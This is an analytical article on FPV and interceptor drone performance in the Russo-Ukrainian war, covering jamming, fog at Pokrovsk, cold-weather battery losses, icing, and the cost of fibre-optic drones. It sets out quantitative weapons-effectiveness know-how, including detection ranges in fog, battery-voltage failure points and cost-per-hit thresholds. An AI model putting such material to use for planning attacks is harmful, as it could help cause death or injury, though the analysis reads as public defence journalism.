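About 3 per cent of Jajcay's sorties failed because Ukrainian units switched on jammers without telling his team. This figure understates how much friendly jamming limited the team, because units usually did warn it, and it then could not fly for up to several hours. Those lost hours should be counted with the refused missions. Infantry and vehicle crews also carried small jammers. Many turned them on as soon as they heard a drone, without checking whose it was, because a soldier in a trench has only a few seconds to decide and waiting could be fatal.

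Drones also interfered with one another. As many as a dozen teams shared a handful of frequencies in the busiest sectors, so a crew might wait half an hour for a free channel. If two drones flew on the same channel, one or both usually crashed. Russian drones used the same frequencies, and interference from one side or the other caused at least 3 per cent of sorties to fail. Buying more drones of the same kind makes this worse, since every extra team needs a channel.

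Better coordination would help, but Watling found that units often had to coordinate jamming at the level of a single platoon, whose vehicles may carry jammers that can block the platoon's own radios. During an assault, Ukrainian commanders sometimes accept this disruption and jam heavily to protect the attacking troops from Russian drones, relying on unguided artillery while their own FPVs are less effective. The Russians had similar trouble early in the war. *Preliminary Lessons in Conventional Warfighting from Russia's Invasion of Ukraine*, from the British defence institute RUSI, observed that Russian units rarely coordinated their electronic warfare with other systems and so had to use them one after the other.

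### How typical the team was

Jajcay's results look slightly better than the average for the Ukrainian front. In *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War*, published in February 2025, Watling and Reynolds estimated that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukrainian FPVs failed to reach their target, which means 20 to 40 per cent reached it. In Jajcay's team 53 per cent did, counting hits that did not explode.

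Part of the gap may come from what each source counted. If the 60 to 80 per cent includes drones that never left the ground, it should be compared with the record for all the drones delivered to Jajcay's team. About 40 per cent of those reached a target (0.75 × 0.53), which is the top of the 20 to 40 per cent success rate that the estimate implies. The two sources cover much the same period, since Watling and Reynolds visited brigades on the Donetsk and Sumy fronts in November 2024 and January 2025. They call their work a series of field notes, so their estimate deserves about as much confidence as an experienced observer's judgement. It deserves more than one team's record only because it draws on several brigades.

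RUSI reported that Ukraine lost 90 per cent of the drones it used between February and July 2022. The figure comes from Ukrainian General Staff data that RUSI could not publish, and RUSI asks readers to treat the report as testimony. It mostly covers reusable drones that looked for targets, and it counts losses over a drone's whole life. A quadcopter lasted about three flights on average and a fixed-wing drone about six. If the risk was the same on every flight, a quadcopter had roughly a one in three chance of being lost each time. A drone could also survive a flight that failed, and only about a third of missions achieved their purpose. Because the 90 per cent loss rate for reusable drones and the 57 per cent failure rate for single-use ones measure different things, the lower figure is not evidence of progress.

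National totals allow a rough check on Jajcay. Ukraine's defence minister announced 819,737 successful drone strikes in 2025, all confirmed on video, according to Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Drone Troops Claim Big Russian Kill Scores*. The number of drones used in those strikes is much less certain. Molloy puts Ukrainian use at an average of more than 200,000 a month that year, or at least 2.4 million. The Institute for the Study of War suggests that FPV production alone was about three million, while Molloy puts it at 4.5 million. Depending on the figure, between 18 and 34 per cent of drones produced a confirmed strike.

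Jajcay's rate of one hit per 3.1 delivered drones is near the better end of that range, but the comparison is rough. The strikes include those by bomber drones, which return and attack again, and this inflates the hit rate. Production includes drones still in storage, which lowers it. The ministry also has an interest in reporting a high count, although video confirmation limits how much it can exaggerate.

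Strike totals are higher for 2026. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's drone output grew 12.7% month-on-month* (2026) reports nearly 180,000 confirmed targets hit in May, 12.7 per cent more than in April. UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian Drones Hit Over 800,000 Russian Military Targets* (2026) puts the year's total at more than 800,000 by 22 June, almost as many as in all of 2025 if the ministry counted the same way. Drones may have become more reliable, or Ukraine may have launched twice as many, but it is impossible to tell without launch figures for the same periods.

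Drones that hit a target also don't always destroy it. Ukrainian tanks and troop carriers with added protection can take 10 to 15 FPV hits and still be worth repairing, according to Watling. Ukrainian analysts told him that drone strikes had destroyed only about half as many Russian guns as public claims suggested, because Russian crews recovered and repaired many of the others.

### Why drones still cause most casualties

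Despite these problems, drones have become the main cause of death and injury at the front. The Star's *Drones dominate Ukraine battlefield four years into fighting* (2026) cites a French study in which drones' share of casualties rose from under 10 per cent in 2022 to as much as 80 per cent in 2025. Molloy also puts the share at about 80 per cent, and attributes 60 to 70 per cent of the Russian equipment damaged or destroyed to small drones. Jajcay thinks 60 to 70 per cent of casualties is broadly right, but notes that this covers all drones, not just FPVs.

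Weapons that usually fail can still do most of the damage if an army launches enough of them. At 200,000 drones a month, even Watling and Reynolds's worst case, in which only one in five arrives, means 40,000 arrivals a month. A lost FPV costs a few hundred dollars and no pilot dies with it, so the crew can try again. If each attempt had an independent 43 per cent chance of success, at least one of three would succeed 81 per cent of the time. Attempts are not independent when a jammer covers the target, because the same jamming stops the second and third drones too. But a crew that meets a jammer can wait or look for a less protected target, and there is always one somewhere along a 1,200-kilometre front.

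Drones' share of casualties also depends on how many casualties other weapons cause. In 2022 Russian firepower, chiefly artillery, caused more than 70 per cent of Ukrainian losses, according to Kaushal and Cranny-Evans. Since then both armies have spread out their troops, leaving fewer dense targets for artillery, and Ukraine has at times been short of shells. These changes would have raised drones' share even if drones had not improved.

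Drones also share credit for kills with other weapons. When a mortar disables a vehicle and an FPV then burns it, the drone may get credit for the kill because its strike is on video. Most of Jajcay's sorties were follow-up strikes of this kind. Drones also find targets for the guns, and guns attack targets that drones fail to hit. One Ukrainian unit suffered 80 per cent casualties in four days from FPVs without ever seeing a Russian soldier. A survivor explained that the Russians sent FPVs first and followed with mortars and artillery if the drones did not get through. An army that works this way can tolerate a success rate of 43 per cent, or much lower, but an infantry section whose only protection against an approaching tank is an FPV team needs that particular drone to work that day.

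Jajcay's figures do not show how often drones hit the wrong target. Casualty shares do not show this either, because they do not separate lawful targets from unlawful ones. The Institute for the Study of War writes that Russian FPV pilots in southern Ukraine have struck plainly civilian targets so often that people call the practice a "human safari". A United Nations inquiry found that it amounted to war crimes and crimes against humanity. The drones in those attacks hit the targets their pilots had chosen, although live video should in theory put a pilot in a better position than most soldiers to spare civilians.

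## Fog and cold on the Ukrainian front, 2025–26

Jajcay's team could refuse a mission when the weather was too bad to fly, but an army that holds its front line mainly with drones has to defend it whenever the enemy attacks. In October and November 2025, Russian troops in the same region attacked repeatedly in fog. In January and February 2026, the coldest weather of the war hampered the interceptor drones that Ukraine was counting on to protect its cities.

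### The fog around Pokrovsk

Ukrainian drones had made the approaches to Pokrovsk, a besieged city in the Donetsk region, so dangerous that Russian soldiers could usually get in only on foot and in small groups. In late October, thick fog spread over much of eastern Ukraine. Russian troops then began to arrive in vehicles, crossing barriers that no infantry guarded, according to *When the Fog of War Is Real* (2025) by Conflict Intelligence Team, a group that tracks the Russian military. Ditches and coils of wire only delay attackers unless someone is watching them, and Ukraine had been using drones to watch these barriers.

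Videos from early November show dozens of Russian soldiers riding into Pokrovsk on motorcycles and in small cars and trucks. They also show some Ukrainian drone strikes, but according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine dominates with drones* (2025), these were too few and too slow to stop the advance. By 11 November the Ukrainian corps defending the city counted more than 300 Russians inside it. Anatolii Tkachenko, who commanded a mortar battery there, told the Milwaukee Independent that Russians were crossing open fields and turning up eight to ten kilometres behind the Ukrainian line. Few soldiers stood in their way; in October the head of a Ukrainian drone project had estimated that there were four to seven infantrymen per kilometre of front.

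Drones that found the attackers often found them late. On 14 November, at Novopavlivka, Russian troops laid a pontoon bridge and moved about ten vehicles across the Vovcha river. The Institute for the Study of War (ISW), in its *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, November 15, 2025*, cites a Ukrainian volunteer who said that the defenders noticed too late but still hit two tanks and five infantry fighting vehicles. Hitting seven of about ten vehicles overstates the defenders' success, because the vehicles had come to deliver infantry, and a Russian blogger wrote that a second wave brought reinforcements for soldiers who had already dismounted.

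A late sighting matters more for an FPV drone than for a gun because the drone takes longer to reach the target. One Ukrainian pilot told the Milwaukee Independent that an FPV takes seven to ten minutes, while artillery can land a shell within 30 seconds of getting a position. In clear weather, a surveillance drone can follow the target and update the FPV pilot. In fog, a soldier may glimpse a motorcycle for a few seconds and report it. At 30 kilometres an hour, it could be five kilometres away when the drone arrives ten minutes later. ISW adds that Ukraine was short of the artillery that could have compensated.

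Fog helped the attackers much less near Dobropillia, north of Pokrovsk. Conflict Intelligence Team found that Ukrainian surveillance drones sometimes spotted armoured columns there late, but the defenders usually destroyed the vehicles before they reached their objectives. One likely reason is that armoured vehicles are loud and keep to a few routes, so crews have a fair idea of where to send their drones. Russian motorcycle troops cleared Ukrainian munitions off one such route ahead of the armour, but Ukraine kept control of Dobropillia.

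Armour soon became rarer at Pokrovsk too. A Ukrainian brigade's spokesperson said that by 16 November the Russians there had gone back to infiltrating in groups of two or three. ISW's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, November 16, 2025* says this was probably because their mechanised assaults had failed. A Ukrainian brigade in a neighbouring sector reported that its ground robots had detected an armoured attack in the fog and sent coordinates for the FPV strikes that repelled it.

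The sources disagree about how much fog mattered in the Zaporizhzhia region, farther south. Conflict Intelligence Team saw little effect, because the Russian offensive was already succeeding before the weather changed. ISW's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, November 11, 2025* describes Russian troops exploiting fog to advance on Huliaipole, in the same region. Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, also blamed bad weather for infiltration near Huliaipole, according to ISW's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, November 12, 2025*. But ISW attributes much of the advance to months of strikes on roads, railways and bridges, and reports that Russian guns were firing about 2,000 shells a day before the Ukrainians withdrew. The two accounts can both be right, since fog probably made an advance that was already under way somewhat easier.

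It is also hard to say how much ground Ukraine lost at Pokrovsk because of the fog. Euromaidan Press wrote that the Russian advance sped up dramatically. ISW called it relatively slow and had seen fewer confirmed advances in early November than in the second half of October. The accounts may differ partly because hundreds of soldiers can enter a city without controlling it. But ISW confirms advances mainly from footage, much of it from drones, so fog also reduces the evidence available. Similarly, a Ukrainian drone commander at Kupiansk had no sign that Russians had entered the town on 14 November, but acknowledged that fog and rain made it harder for his drones to check.

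Fog hid Ukrainians as well. They used it to move fresh troops into Myrnohrad, a neighbouring town that the Russians had nearly surrounded. Tkachenko said his mortars fired only in fog, rain or snow, because at other times something was always flying overhead. Lyubka (2026), a Ukrainian writer and soldier, notes in the essay *Winter is Russia's weapon* that low fog allows quick evacuation of the wounded. The Russians still gained more from it, because they were attacking and had more men to send.

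### How fog hides a vehicle

In fog, some of the light from a vehicle never reaches the camera, while scattered daylight from elsewhere does, so the vehicle fades into an even grey. If C0 is the vehicle's contrast with its background at close range, its contrast at distance d is

C = C0 × e^(−σd)

where σ is larger the thicker the fog. Meteorologists commonly define visibility as the distance at which only 2 per cent of the contrast is left, which is roughly the least that a human eye can detect. Since e^(−3.9) is about 0.02, visibility is about 3.9/σ. When visibility is 200 metres, σ is therefore about 0.0195 per metre.

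| Distance from the target | Contrast left when visibility is 200 m |
|---|---|
| 15 m | 75% |
| 50 m | 38% |
| 100 m | 14% |
| 200 m | 2% |
| 300 m | 0.3% |

Contrast falls by the same factor with every extra metre, so the target disappears quickly. Typical digital video has 256 levels of brightness. At 300 metres in this fog, even a black vehicle on white snow would differ from its surroundings by less than one level, so a pilot or a program would have practically nothing to detect.

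Climbing above the fog doesn't help much, because the crew can still make out little except what is almost directly below. If the layer is 100 metres thick, a camera pointing straight down through it keeps 14 per cent of the contrast. One pointing 30 degrees below the horizon looks through 200 metres of fog and keeps only 2 per cent.

Fog hinders searching more than attacking. If a surveillance crew can spot a vehicle two kilometres to either side in clear air, each flight covers a strip four kilometres wide. If fog cuts that distance to 100 metres, the strip is only 200 metres wide, and the crew needs 20 flights to search the same area. A crew that already knows where the target is has a much easier job, which is why the coordinates from those ground robots were so useful.

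Even with coordinates, the drone has to get close to its target before the pilot can see it in fog. The defence journalist David Axe (2025) wrote in *Fog Can Blind FPV Drones & Jamming Can Ground Them* that fog can blind an FPV crew unless something else, such as a ground robot or an intercepted radio signal, guides the drone to within about 15 metres of the target. By the formula, that is closer than necessary in fog with 200 metres of visibility, but it fits fog with about 30 metres, as thick as the worst at Shusha in 2020. From 15 metres away, at 20 metres a second, the pilot would have less than a second to recognise the vehicle and correct the drone's aim.

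### Thermal cameras and the claim that drones can see through fog

A thermal camera works in darkness and haze because it records the infrared radiation that warm objects give off. Most haze particles are smaller than a thousandth of a millimetre, so they scatter visible light much more than thermal infrared, whose wavelength is some 20 times longer. Fog droplets are often at least ten times larger than haze particles, about as large as the infrared wavelengths or larger, so dense fog can scatter and absorb infrared nearly as strongly as visible light.

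The thermal camera may still have some advantage, because a running engine is so much warmer than its surroundings. If visibility is 200 metres and the fog weakens infrared as much as visible light, an engine 30°C warmer than the field around it appears 0.6°C warmer from 200 metres away and 0.09°C warmer from 300 metres. A camera that can detect a difference of 0.05°C could just pick it up at 300 metres. A soldier whose clothes are 5°C warmer than the field would appear only 0.1°C warmer at 200 metres and would be invisible to the same camera at 300. Real conditions are often worse, since damp and a lack of sunshine even out the temperatures of everything in view.

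Soldiers' reports broadly agree with this. In ArmyInform's *In cold weather, FPVs are more capricious, bomb-droppers more stable* (2026), an officer of Ukraine's Rubizh brigade said that crews struggled to identify targets in heavy fog whether their drone carried a thermal or a night camera.

Axe has reported more encouraging results from newer drones. In late 2025 a drone battalion in Ukraine's 1st Azov Corps was using FPVs with software that, he wrote, could pick out the shapes of vehicles in poor visibility. A year later, in *The Russians Attacked Under Fog* (2026), he wrote that Darts, Ukrainian attack drones with a reported range of 40 to 60 kilometres, "see through fog", though a few Russian survivors slipped past. In *Ukraine’s pricey mid-range drones hit Russian vehicles up close again* (2026), he reported further hits in fog by crews using these larger drones against assault groups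 much closer than their usual targets.

The hits are believable, but saying the drones "see through" fog is too strong. A good thermal camera could find a hot vehicle in moderate fog at a distance where a cheap FPV camera shows only grey. Fog is also patchy, and someone else may have located the vehicles first, as in Axe's own account of FPV attacks in 2025. According to Russian military sources, the Darts has an antenna that stays pointed at its relay, which would help its pilot keep control at low altitude but would not improve the picture. Footage of a successful strike doesn't show how many other drones flew into the same fog and found nothing.

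The best-documented fog of autumn 2026 came on 13 November, when Russian troops attacked towards Kramatorsk and Sloviansk, the last big Ukrainian-held cities in the Donetsk region. *As Fog Settled On The East, Russia Attacked Three Ways* (Axe, 2026) reports that the fog lasted nine hours and halved the number of Ukrainian drone sorties. The attacks had mixed results. One armoured column had no chance of succeeding after Ukrainian forces spotted it about 14 kilometres before it reached the contested zone.

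The daily count kept by Ukraine's drone forces, apparently of Russian soldiers hit, fell 36 per cent, from 688 on 12 November to 437 on the 13th, according to Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine's drone forces beat their daily record for Russian troops hit*. If hits normally come evenly through the day, halving them for nine hours would lower the total by only 19 per cent. Bad weather may have lasted longer elsewhere on the front, or the previous day's count may have been unusually high, but two days of counts can't show which. The setback was brief, and the drone forces had set a new record by 23 November.

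Fog was also much rarer than in the previous autumn, Axe reported in *Russian troops love fog* (2026). He expected the clearer weather and better Ukrainian drones to make the winter very hard for Russian troops. Because the new drones faced fog less often, it is difficult to judge them by how well the front held in 2026.

Ukrainian commanders have relied on more than better cameras. In 24 Kanal's *Россияне используют туман для прорывов* (2026) ("The Russians are using fog for breakthroughs"), Dmytro Filatov, who commands an assault regiment, discussed the role of barriers, artillery and armoured vehicles in stopping attacks. None of these depends on a clear view from the air, although gunners still need someone to tell them where to fire.

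### Interceptor drones in the winter of 2026

In January and February 2026, temperatures at the front fell to −20°C while Russia attacked Ukrainian power stations with missiles and Shaheds, long-range attack drones of Iranian design. Ukraine was running short of anti-aircraft missiles and had invested heavily in interceptor drones to use in place of some of them. The then defence minister said in January that troops were receiving 1,500 interceptor drones a day.

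The Kyiv Independent's *Winter has grounded Ukraine's interceptor drones, gutting Kyiv's air defense* (2026) explains why frost and cloud can disable interceptors while Shaheds keep flying. Most interceptors run on lithium batteries and need a pilot who can see the target. A Shahed has a piston or jet engine that produces its own heat, spends more of its flight above the clouds and depends more on automatic guidance.

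Pilots said cold weather shortened flights and caused more breakdowns, but did not say it grounded their drones. A soldier called Ali told Wojazer and Vermaak (2026), in *Bitter cold complicates Ukraine's drone defence*, that his interceptor's camera froze in flight and ruined the mission. Another unit said its light polystyrene aircraft could short-circuit or break up in the air, but also that it worked in any weather.

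No published figures show how many Shaheds got through because of the cold, and the General Staff refused to discuss how effective the interceptors were. Weather was also not the only problem. Vladyslav, a pilot near Kostiantynivka who believes he has brought down more than 60 Russian drones, said that his unit received too few interceptors and that Russian surveillance drones had begun to dodge automatically. On 12 February, Syrskyi wrote that anti-aircraft missiles remained the main and most effective weapon in difficult weather, and listed interceptor drones among the means for favourable weather. His statement is better evidence than any single crew's account, particularly since he had every reason to speak well of a weapon that Ukraine had promoted heavily.

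By September 2026 Ukraine was shooting down 90 to 95 per cent of ordinary Shaheds, according to the opinion article *Russia's faster Shaheds could rival ballistic missiles this winter* (Moskalenko, 2026). The figure covers the air defences as a whole and dates from before the cold returned, so it doesn't show that interceptors can now cope with frost. Russia has meanwhile introduced faster Shaheds.

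### What cold does to a battery

Cold raises a battery's internal resistance, so more of its voltage is lost inside it. If the battery supplies V0 volts with nothing connected, the motors receive

V = V0 − I × R

where I is the current and R the internal resistance. Suppose a 22-volt battery has a resistance of 0.03 ohms when warm and 0.09 ohms when cold. At full throttle the motors draw 60 amps, so they receive 20.2 volts from the warm battery and 16.6 from the cold one. If the drone's electronics shut down below 18 volts, it falls out of the sky with charge still in the battery. At a gentle 20 amps, the cold battery also delivers 20.2 volts and the drone keeps flying.

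It therefore makes sense that Vladyslav's crew keeps its drones warm, launches them as soon as they are outside, and flies gently until the battery has heated up. The current heats the battery, since the voltage lost inside it turns into heat.

Cold also reduces a battery's usable charge. An instructor quoted in RBC-Ukraine's *Зима на фронті* ("Winter at the front") gave the example of a drone that flies for about an hour in summer and 40 minutes in winter on the same batteries. His figures were an illustration, not a test result, but manufacturers also put the loss at around a third.

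Insulation and heaters help but add weight. A manufacturer cited in 24 Kanal's *Як мороз та сніг на фронті змінюють війну дронів і наземних роботів* (2026) ("How frost and snow at the front are changing the war of drones and ground robots") said crews therefore have to choose between a smaller explosive charge and a shorter range. Most drones have an official limit of about −10°C. Crews have flown at −28°C with careful preparation, but an interceptor crew may not have time to prepare when a Shahed is approaching.

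### Wind, and the pilot who stays low

Wind reduces range because a drone flies through air that is itself moving. Take an interceptor with an airspeed of 100 kilometres an hour and 12 minutes of battery. In still air it covers

100 × 12/60 = 20 kilometres

Into a headwind of 40 kilometres an hour, it moves over the ground at only 60, and its range is

60 × 12/60 = 12 kilometres

If cold also removes 30 per cent of the charge, the drone can fly for 8.4 minutes and cover 8.4 kilometres. A target 10 kilometres away, within easy reach in mild, calm weather, is now out of range. A faster interceptor would lose a smaller share of its speed to the wind but drain its battery sooner.

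Vladyslav's first advice to new pilots is not to fight the wind, which is usually weaker near the ground. For a target 10 kilometres away, with a headwind of 40 kilometres an hour at a height of 500 metres, he would fly the first eight kilometres as low and gently as possible and then climb gradually. If the headwind near the ground is 15 kilometres an hour, the low stretch takes about 5.6 minutes and the last two kilometres take two minutes. The total of 7.6 minutes is within the cold battery's 8.4, so this route recovers most of the lost range, although the climb would use up some of the remaining battery time.

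Strong wind can also ground surveillance drones. Lee, a professor of applied ethics at the University of Portsmouth, gives a wind limit of about 12 metres a second, or 43 kilometres an hour, for the Mavic 3, a small Chinese quadcopter that many Ukrainian units use. The Shark, a larger winged drone, can fly in winds of up to 20 metres a second, but not in rain or snow. According to Conflict Intelligence Team, Russian troops near Lyman established a river crossing during strong winds, when fewer surveillance drones were flying. The air was presumably clear enough for drones to have seen the troops.

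### Ice on propellers, lenses and antennas

Ice forms in damp air near freezing, so −2°C with fog can be worse for a propeller than a dry −20°C. An engineer at a Ukrainian drone academy told RBC-Ukraine that severe frost was often less dangerous than wind, moisture and precipitation at temperatures near zero. Ice also builds up on wings, where it adds drag and, as Lee explains, makes the aircraft more likely to stall.

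A drone can also take off in air above freezing and ice up as it climbs. Lyubka describes propellers that pick up moisture in fog and freeze at altitude. Air usually cools by about 0.65°C for every 100 metres of height, so a drone that leaves the ground wet at +2°C may reach freezing air at around 300 metres. The chief designer at Fire Point, a Ukrainian maker of long-range drones, told Wojazer and Vermaak that his company rubs its aircraft with lard to protect them from ice.

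Lyubka writes that a camera lens can mist over when the temperature changes after take-off, however sensitive the camera is. Keeping the whole drone warm before launch protects the battery but makes that temperature change sharper. Heated optics can solve the problem, though they use some power. Ice on an antenna weakens the radio link and distorts its coverage, so the pilot may lose control near the edge of the drone's range, even without jamming.

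### Why bombers coped better than FPVs

The Rubizh officer told ArmyInform that reusable bomber drones worked more steadily in the cold than FPVs did. He said cold sharply cut FPVs' flight time, made their power supply less stable and made them more likely to be lost before reaching their targets. He gave no figures. The bombers' advantage applied only to cold, since in fog they had the same trouble finding targets as FPVs.

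Size probably explains much of the difference. RBC-Ukraine's *Виробники зброї розповіли, на що критично впливає мороз на фронті* ("Arms makers explain what frost critically affects at the front") reports that small electric drones suffer most because they have so little power and energy to spare. A bigger battery also cools more slowly, because doubling its length, width and height halves its surface area relative to its volume. An FPV also needs bursts of full power to chase and dive, and a cold battery can't provide them. A bomber can fly to its target at a steady speed, and if the battery runs low early, its crew can turn it back.

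In some ways, winter made it easier for drones to find soldiers. Fresh snow shows their tracks, bare trees hide less, and a warm body stands out more against cold ground, so infantry who left cover in clear, freezing weather were in great danger. A drone crew that could keep its batteries warm might do better on a bright day at −15°C than in November drizzle.

### What software can make up for

Software can reduce some of these losses because they depend partly on how the drone is controlled. It can hold a drone steady in gusts, choose a height with less wind, limit the throttle until the battery is warm, and turn back while there is enough charge to get home. These measures do not restore charge to a cold battery or remove ice from a blade. Automatic guidance could also help in the last seconds of an interception, but Vladyslav complained that the interceptors his unit received still lacked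 it.

Recognition software may also find a fainter target than a tired pilot can, but fog limits what that is worth. If a program needs only half as much contrast as a person, it can recognise the target from farther away by

ln 2 ÷ σ = 0.69 ÷ 0.0195 ≈ 35 metres

when visibility is 200 metres. A program ten times as sensitive as a person would gain about 120 metres. For an FPV at 20 metres a second, an extra 35 metres is nearly two seconds, which could well turn a miss into a hit. It hardly helps a crew that is searching several square kilometres for a column nobody has reported.

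In fog, a different sensor can help more than better software. Radar waves pass through fog with little loss, and Lee points out that American radar satellites can detect movement on the ground on cloudy days. Ground robots can watch a road from beside it. An army would have to buy these sensors, place them and connect them to its drone crews before the fog arrives.

Relying on software to recognise targets in fog could also raise the share of strikes that hit the wrong target. Axe says the new FPVs can pick out the shapes of vehicles, and a faint shape may be enough to tell a tank from a haystack. But many of the Russians who entered Pokrovsk came in ordinary cars, and a Ukrainian brigade commander said some were dressed as civilians. In that fog, a car's outline would not have been enough for a pilot or a program to determine whether to attack it.

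## Fibre-optic drones and the supply of parts

More than a third of the sorties in Jajcay's record failed because of jamming or radio interference. A drone that trails a glass fibre avoids those failures because its pilot steers it through the fibre instead of by radio. Both armies first tried such drones in late 2023, and by 2025 the drones could destroy a tank 40 kilometres from the pilot, according to Kyiv Post's *Price of Chinese Fiber-Optic Cable Doubles as Russia Doubles Down on Drones*. But each flight uses up kilometres of fibre, and most of that fibre is from China, as are most of the other parts in a small drone.

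### How the fibre works

The drone carries a spool of optical fibre, a strand of glass about as thick as a human hair. One end stays with the pilot, and the rest unwinds behind the drone and settles on the ground, so the drone doesn't have to drag kilometres of cable. A small module at each end converts electrical signals into pulses of light and back again, which lets the fibre carry commands to the drone and video to the pilot.

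Good fibre loses about 0.2 decibels of light per kilometre. After 50 kilometres, the share that remains is

10^(−0.2 × 50 ÷ 10) = 0.1

A suitable receiver can work with a tenth of the light, so the pilot's picture can be as clear over the target as at launch.

The control link of a fibre-optic drone has no radio receiver to jam, and radio noise does not affect light inside glass. The U.S. Army's *Fiber Optic Drones* explains that the drone is also hard to detect, because its electronics give off only very weak signals. Its crew also does not have to wait for a free channel or worry about jammers on its own side.

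A fibre-optic drone doesn't need a clear line of sight to its pilot, so the pilot keeps the video picture when the drone flies behind trees or hills. News Sniffer's *‘They cannot be jammed’*, a copy of a press report, describes a Russian video in which a fibre-optic drone flies a few centimetres above the ground into a barn and hits a howitzer. In the same report, a medic at Pokrovsk said these drones had made it impossible to evacuate the wounded by day.

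### Branches, sharp turns and ice

The fibre tangles easily in undergrowth and snaps if it bends at the wrong angle, according to The Moscow Times' *A revolution in drone warfare*. A car or animal crossing the fibre can also break it. The risk grows with distance because more fibre lies on the ground where something can cut it.

Sharp turns are risky because they can bend the fibre too tightly. Light stays inside the fibre because it strikes the edge of the glass at a shallow angle, and in a tight bend some of it escapes. Drone makers use a grade called G.657.A2, which tolerates tight bends and can therefore be wound on a small spool. A pilot must still avoid jerking the fibre or flying loops around trees.

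The fibre also adds weight. A standard fibre with its plastic coating is a quarter of a millimetre across and weighs roughly 70 grams per kilometre. Fifty kilometres of it weigh about 3.5 kilograms without the spool, which is more than the explosive charge on many small FPVs. A long-range fibre-optic drone therefore needs a bigger frame and battery or a smaller charge.

Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's jam-proof drones have one weakness* reported that a mid-January freeze grounded the fibre-optic drones at a training centre in Kyiv. Richard Fellows, a retired head of an American fibre-optics company, explained that moisture freezes between the loops on the spool and makes them stick, though cold does not damage the glass itself. Ice also forms on fibre that has already unwound, making it more likely to snap or freeze to a branch. A sheath around the spool helps but adds weight. A drone tester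 had heard of the problem from ten teams, but he did not say how many flights they had lost to it.

The light modules typically work reliably only between 0 and 70°C, and a Ukrainian analyst told Euromaidan Press that freezing could weaken the signal by 20 to 50 per cent. Losing half the light is equivalent to adding 15 kilometres of fibre (3 decibels ÷ 0.2 decibels per kilometre), so on shorter flights a broken fibre is probably the greater danger.

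### Why a spool went from $300 to $2,500

The price of a 50-kilometre spool has risen from about $300 to about $2,500, far more than the price of a whole radio-controlled FPV, which can cost as little as $350, according to Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine gained the upper hand in the drone war against Russia*. The spool prices match those that Dimko Zhluktenko, a Ukrainian drone operator, gave for his own unit's purchases in a May 2026 post, which DroneXL (2026) reported a day later. They are one buyer's prices for finished spools, not a market average.

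Market prices have risen nearly as steeply. The Financial Times reported in November 2026 that high-quality fibre had gone from about $4 a kilometre to almost $30 that spring. At $30, the fibre for a 50-kilometre spool costs $1,500, and winding, transport and middlemen could account for much of the remaining $1,000. Kyiv Post found that the price of standard fibre in China had risen much less, from $2.33 to $5.83 a kilometre in the year to January 2026. Some buyers have faced steeper increases than Zhluktenko's unit. BlueBird Tech, a Ukrainian manufacturer, reported a tenfold rise, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center buildout triggers massive fiber optic cable shortage*.

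Much of the new demand for fibre comes from AI data centres, which use the same bend-tolerant grade as drones. Kyiv Post estimated that Russia and Ukraine together use 50 to 60 million kilometres a year in the war. The Chinese investment bank Huatai, cited by the Financial Times, forecast that sales of fibre for drones could reach 146 million kilometres in 2026, up 155 per cent. That implies about 57 million for 2025, which agrees with Kyiv Post's estimate. The 2026 figure looks high, because it would supply 22 kilometres of fibre for each of the 6.5 million FPVs that the two countries plan to build, including the radio-controlled ones, which need none.

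Fibre supply can't grow quickly. Manufacturers draw fibre from thick glass rods called preforms, and a new preform plant takes 18 to 24 months to build, according to the American Ceramic Society. Ukraine also reduced supply when its drones twice hit Russia's only optical-fibre plant, in Saransk, in April and May 2025. The plant was still shut nearly a year later. Russia replaced the lost output with Chinese fibre, so the strikes increased competition for the fibre Ukraine buys, as DroneXL points out.

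### Two armies with the same suppliers

China makes more than half of the world's optical fibre, and only a few of its companies can produce it in bulk. Ukraine makes none and winds its spools from imported fibre. A Ukrainian trader told the Financial Times that Russia buys centrally, in huge quantities and directly from Chinese suppliers, while Ukraine splits its orders among hundreds of companies and middlemen. Chinese suppliers raised their prices for Russian customers by 2.5 to 4 times in 2026, according to Militarnyi's *Russia Faces Fiber Optic Price Surge from China*.

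China says it strictly controls exports with military uses but does not classify fibre as one, according to a summary of the Financial Times report. Data centres and telephone companies buy the same fibre, so a seller can rarely be sure where a shipment will end up. The Insider's *Chinese firm markets AI-guided interceptor drones and long-range fiber-optic systems* (2026) reports that one company openly offers Russian customers lengths of up to 100 kilometres.

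It is unclear which army would suffer more from a shortage. In May 2026 the Kyiv Independent described Ukraine as far less reliant on cable drones than Russia, and Zhluktenko said their use had declined. But in September Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reported that cable drones made up 70 per cent of the drones used by Ukraine's National Guard, up from about a fifth. The Guard is only one part of Ukraine's forces, so both accounts could be accurate. But if other units have also increased their use of cable drones this much, the May description is out of date.

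### When a cable drone is worth its price

The average cost of a hit is the price of a drone divided by its success rate. Suppose a cable drone costs $2,850, which is a $350 FPV plus a $2,500 spool, and hits its target 70 per cent of the time. Each hit then costs about $4,070. A radio drone costs the same per hit if its success rate p satisfies

350 ÷ p = 2,850 ÷ 0.7, so p = 350 × 0.7 ÷ 2,850 ≈ 0.086

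Fibre-optic drones are therefore cheaper per hit only where radio drones succeed less than about 9 per cent of the time. Jajcay's team succeeded 43 per cent of the time, so at $350 a drone, each hit cost about $810.

The 70 per cent is an assumption, but Jajcay's record makes it plausible. In that record, 37 of every 100 sorties failed because of jamming or interference. Of the other 63, 43 succeeded, or 68 per cent. Broken cables would lower that rate, and a clear picture all the way to the target would raise it.

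The result depends heavily on the price and length of the fibre.

| Spool | Price of spool | Price of drone with spool | Radio success rate below which cable is cheaper per hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km, old price | $300 | $650 | 38% |
| 50 km, 2026 price | $2,500 | $2,850 | 9% |
| 30 km, 2026 price | about $1,000 | $1,350 | 18% |
| 10 km at $30 a km | $300 | $650 | 38% |

Watling and Reynolds estimated that only 20 to 40 per cent of Ukrainian FPVs reached their targets, so at the old price even a drone with a 50-kilometre cable was good value on much of the front. It is now good value only under very heavy jamming. A 10-kilometre spool is still about as economical as the 50-kilometre one used to be, and most FPV kills happen close to the front. All these thresholds slightly overstate the cable drone's value because they leave out the bigger frame and battery that a heavy spool needs.

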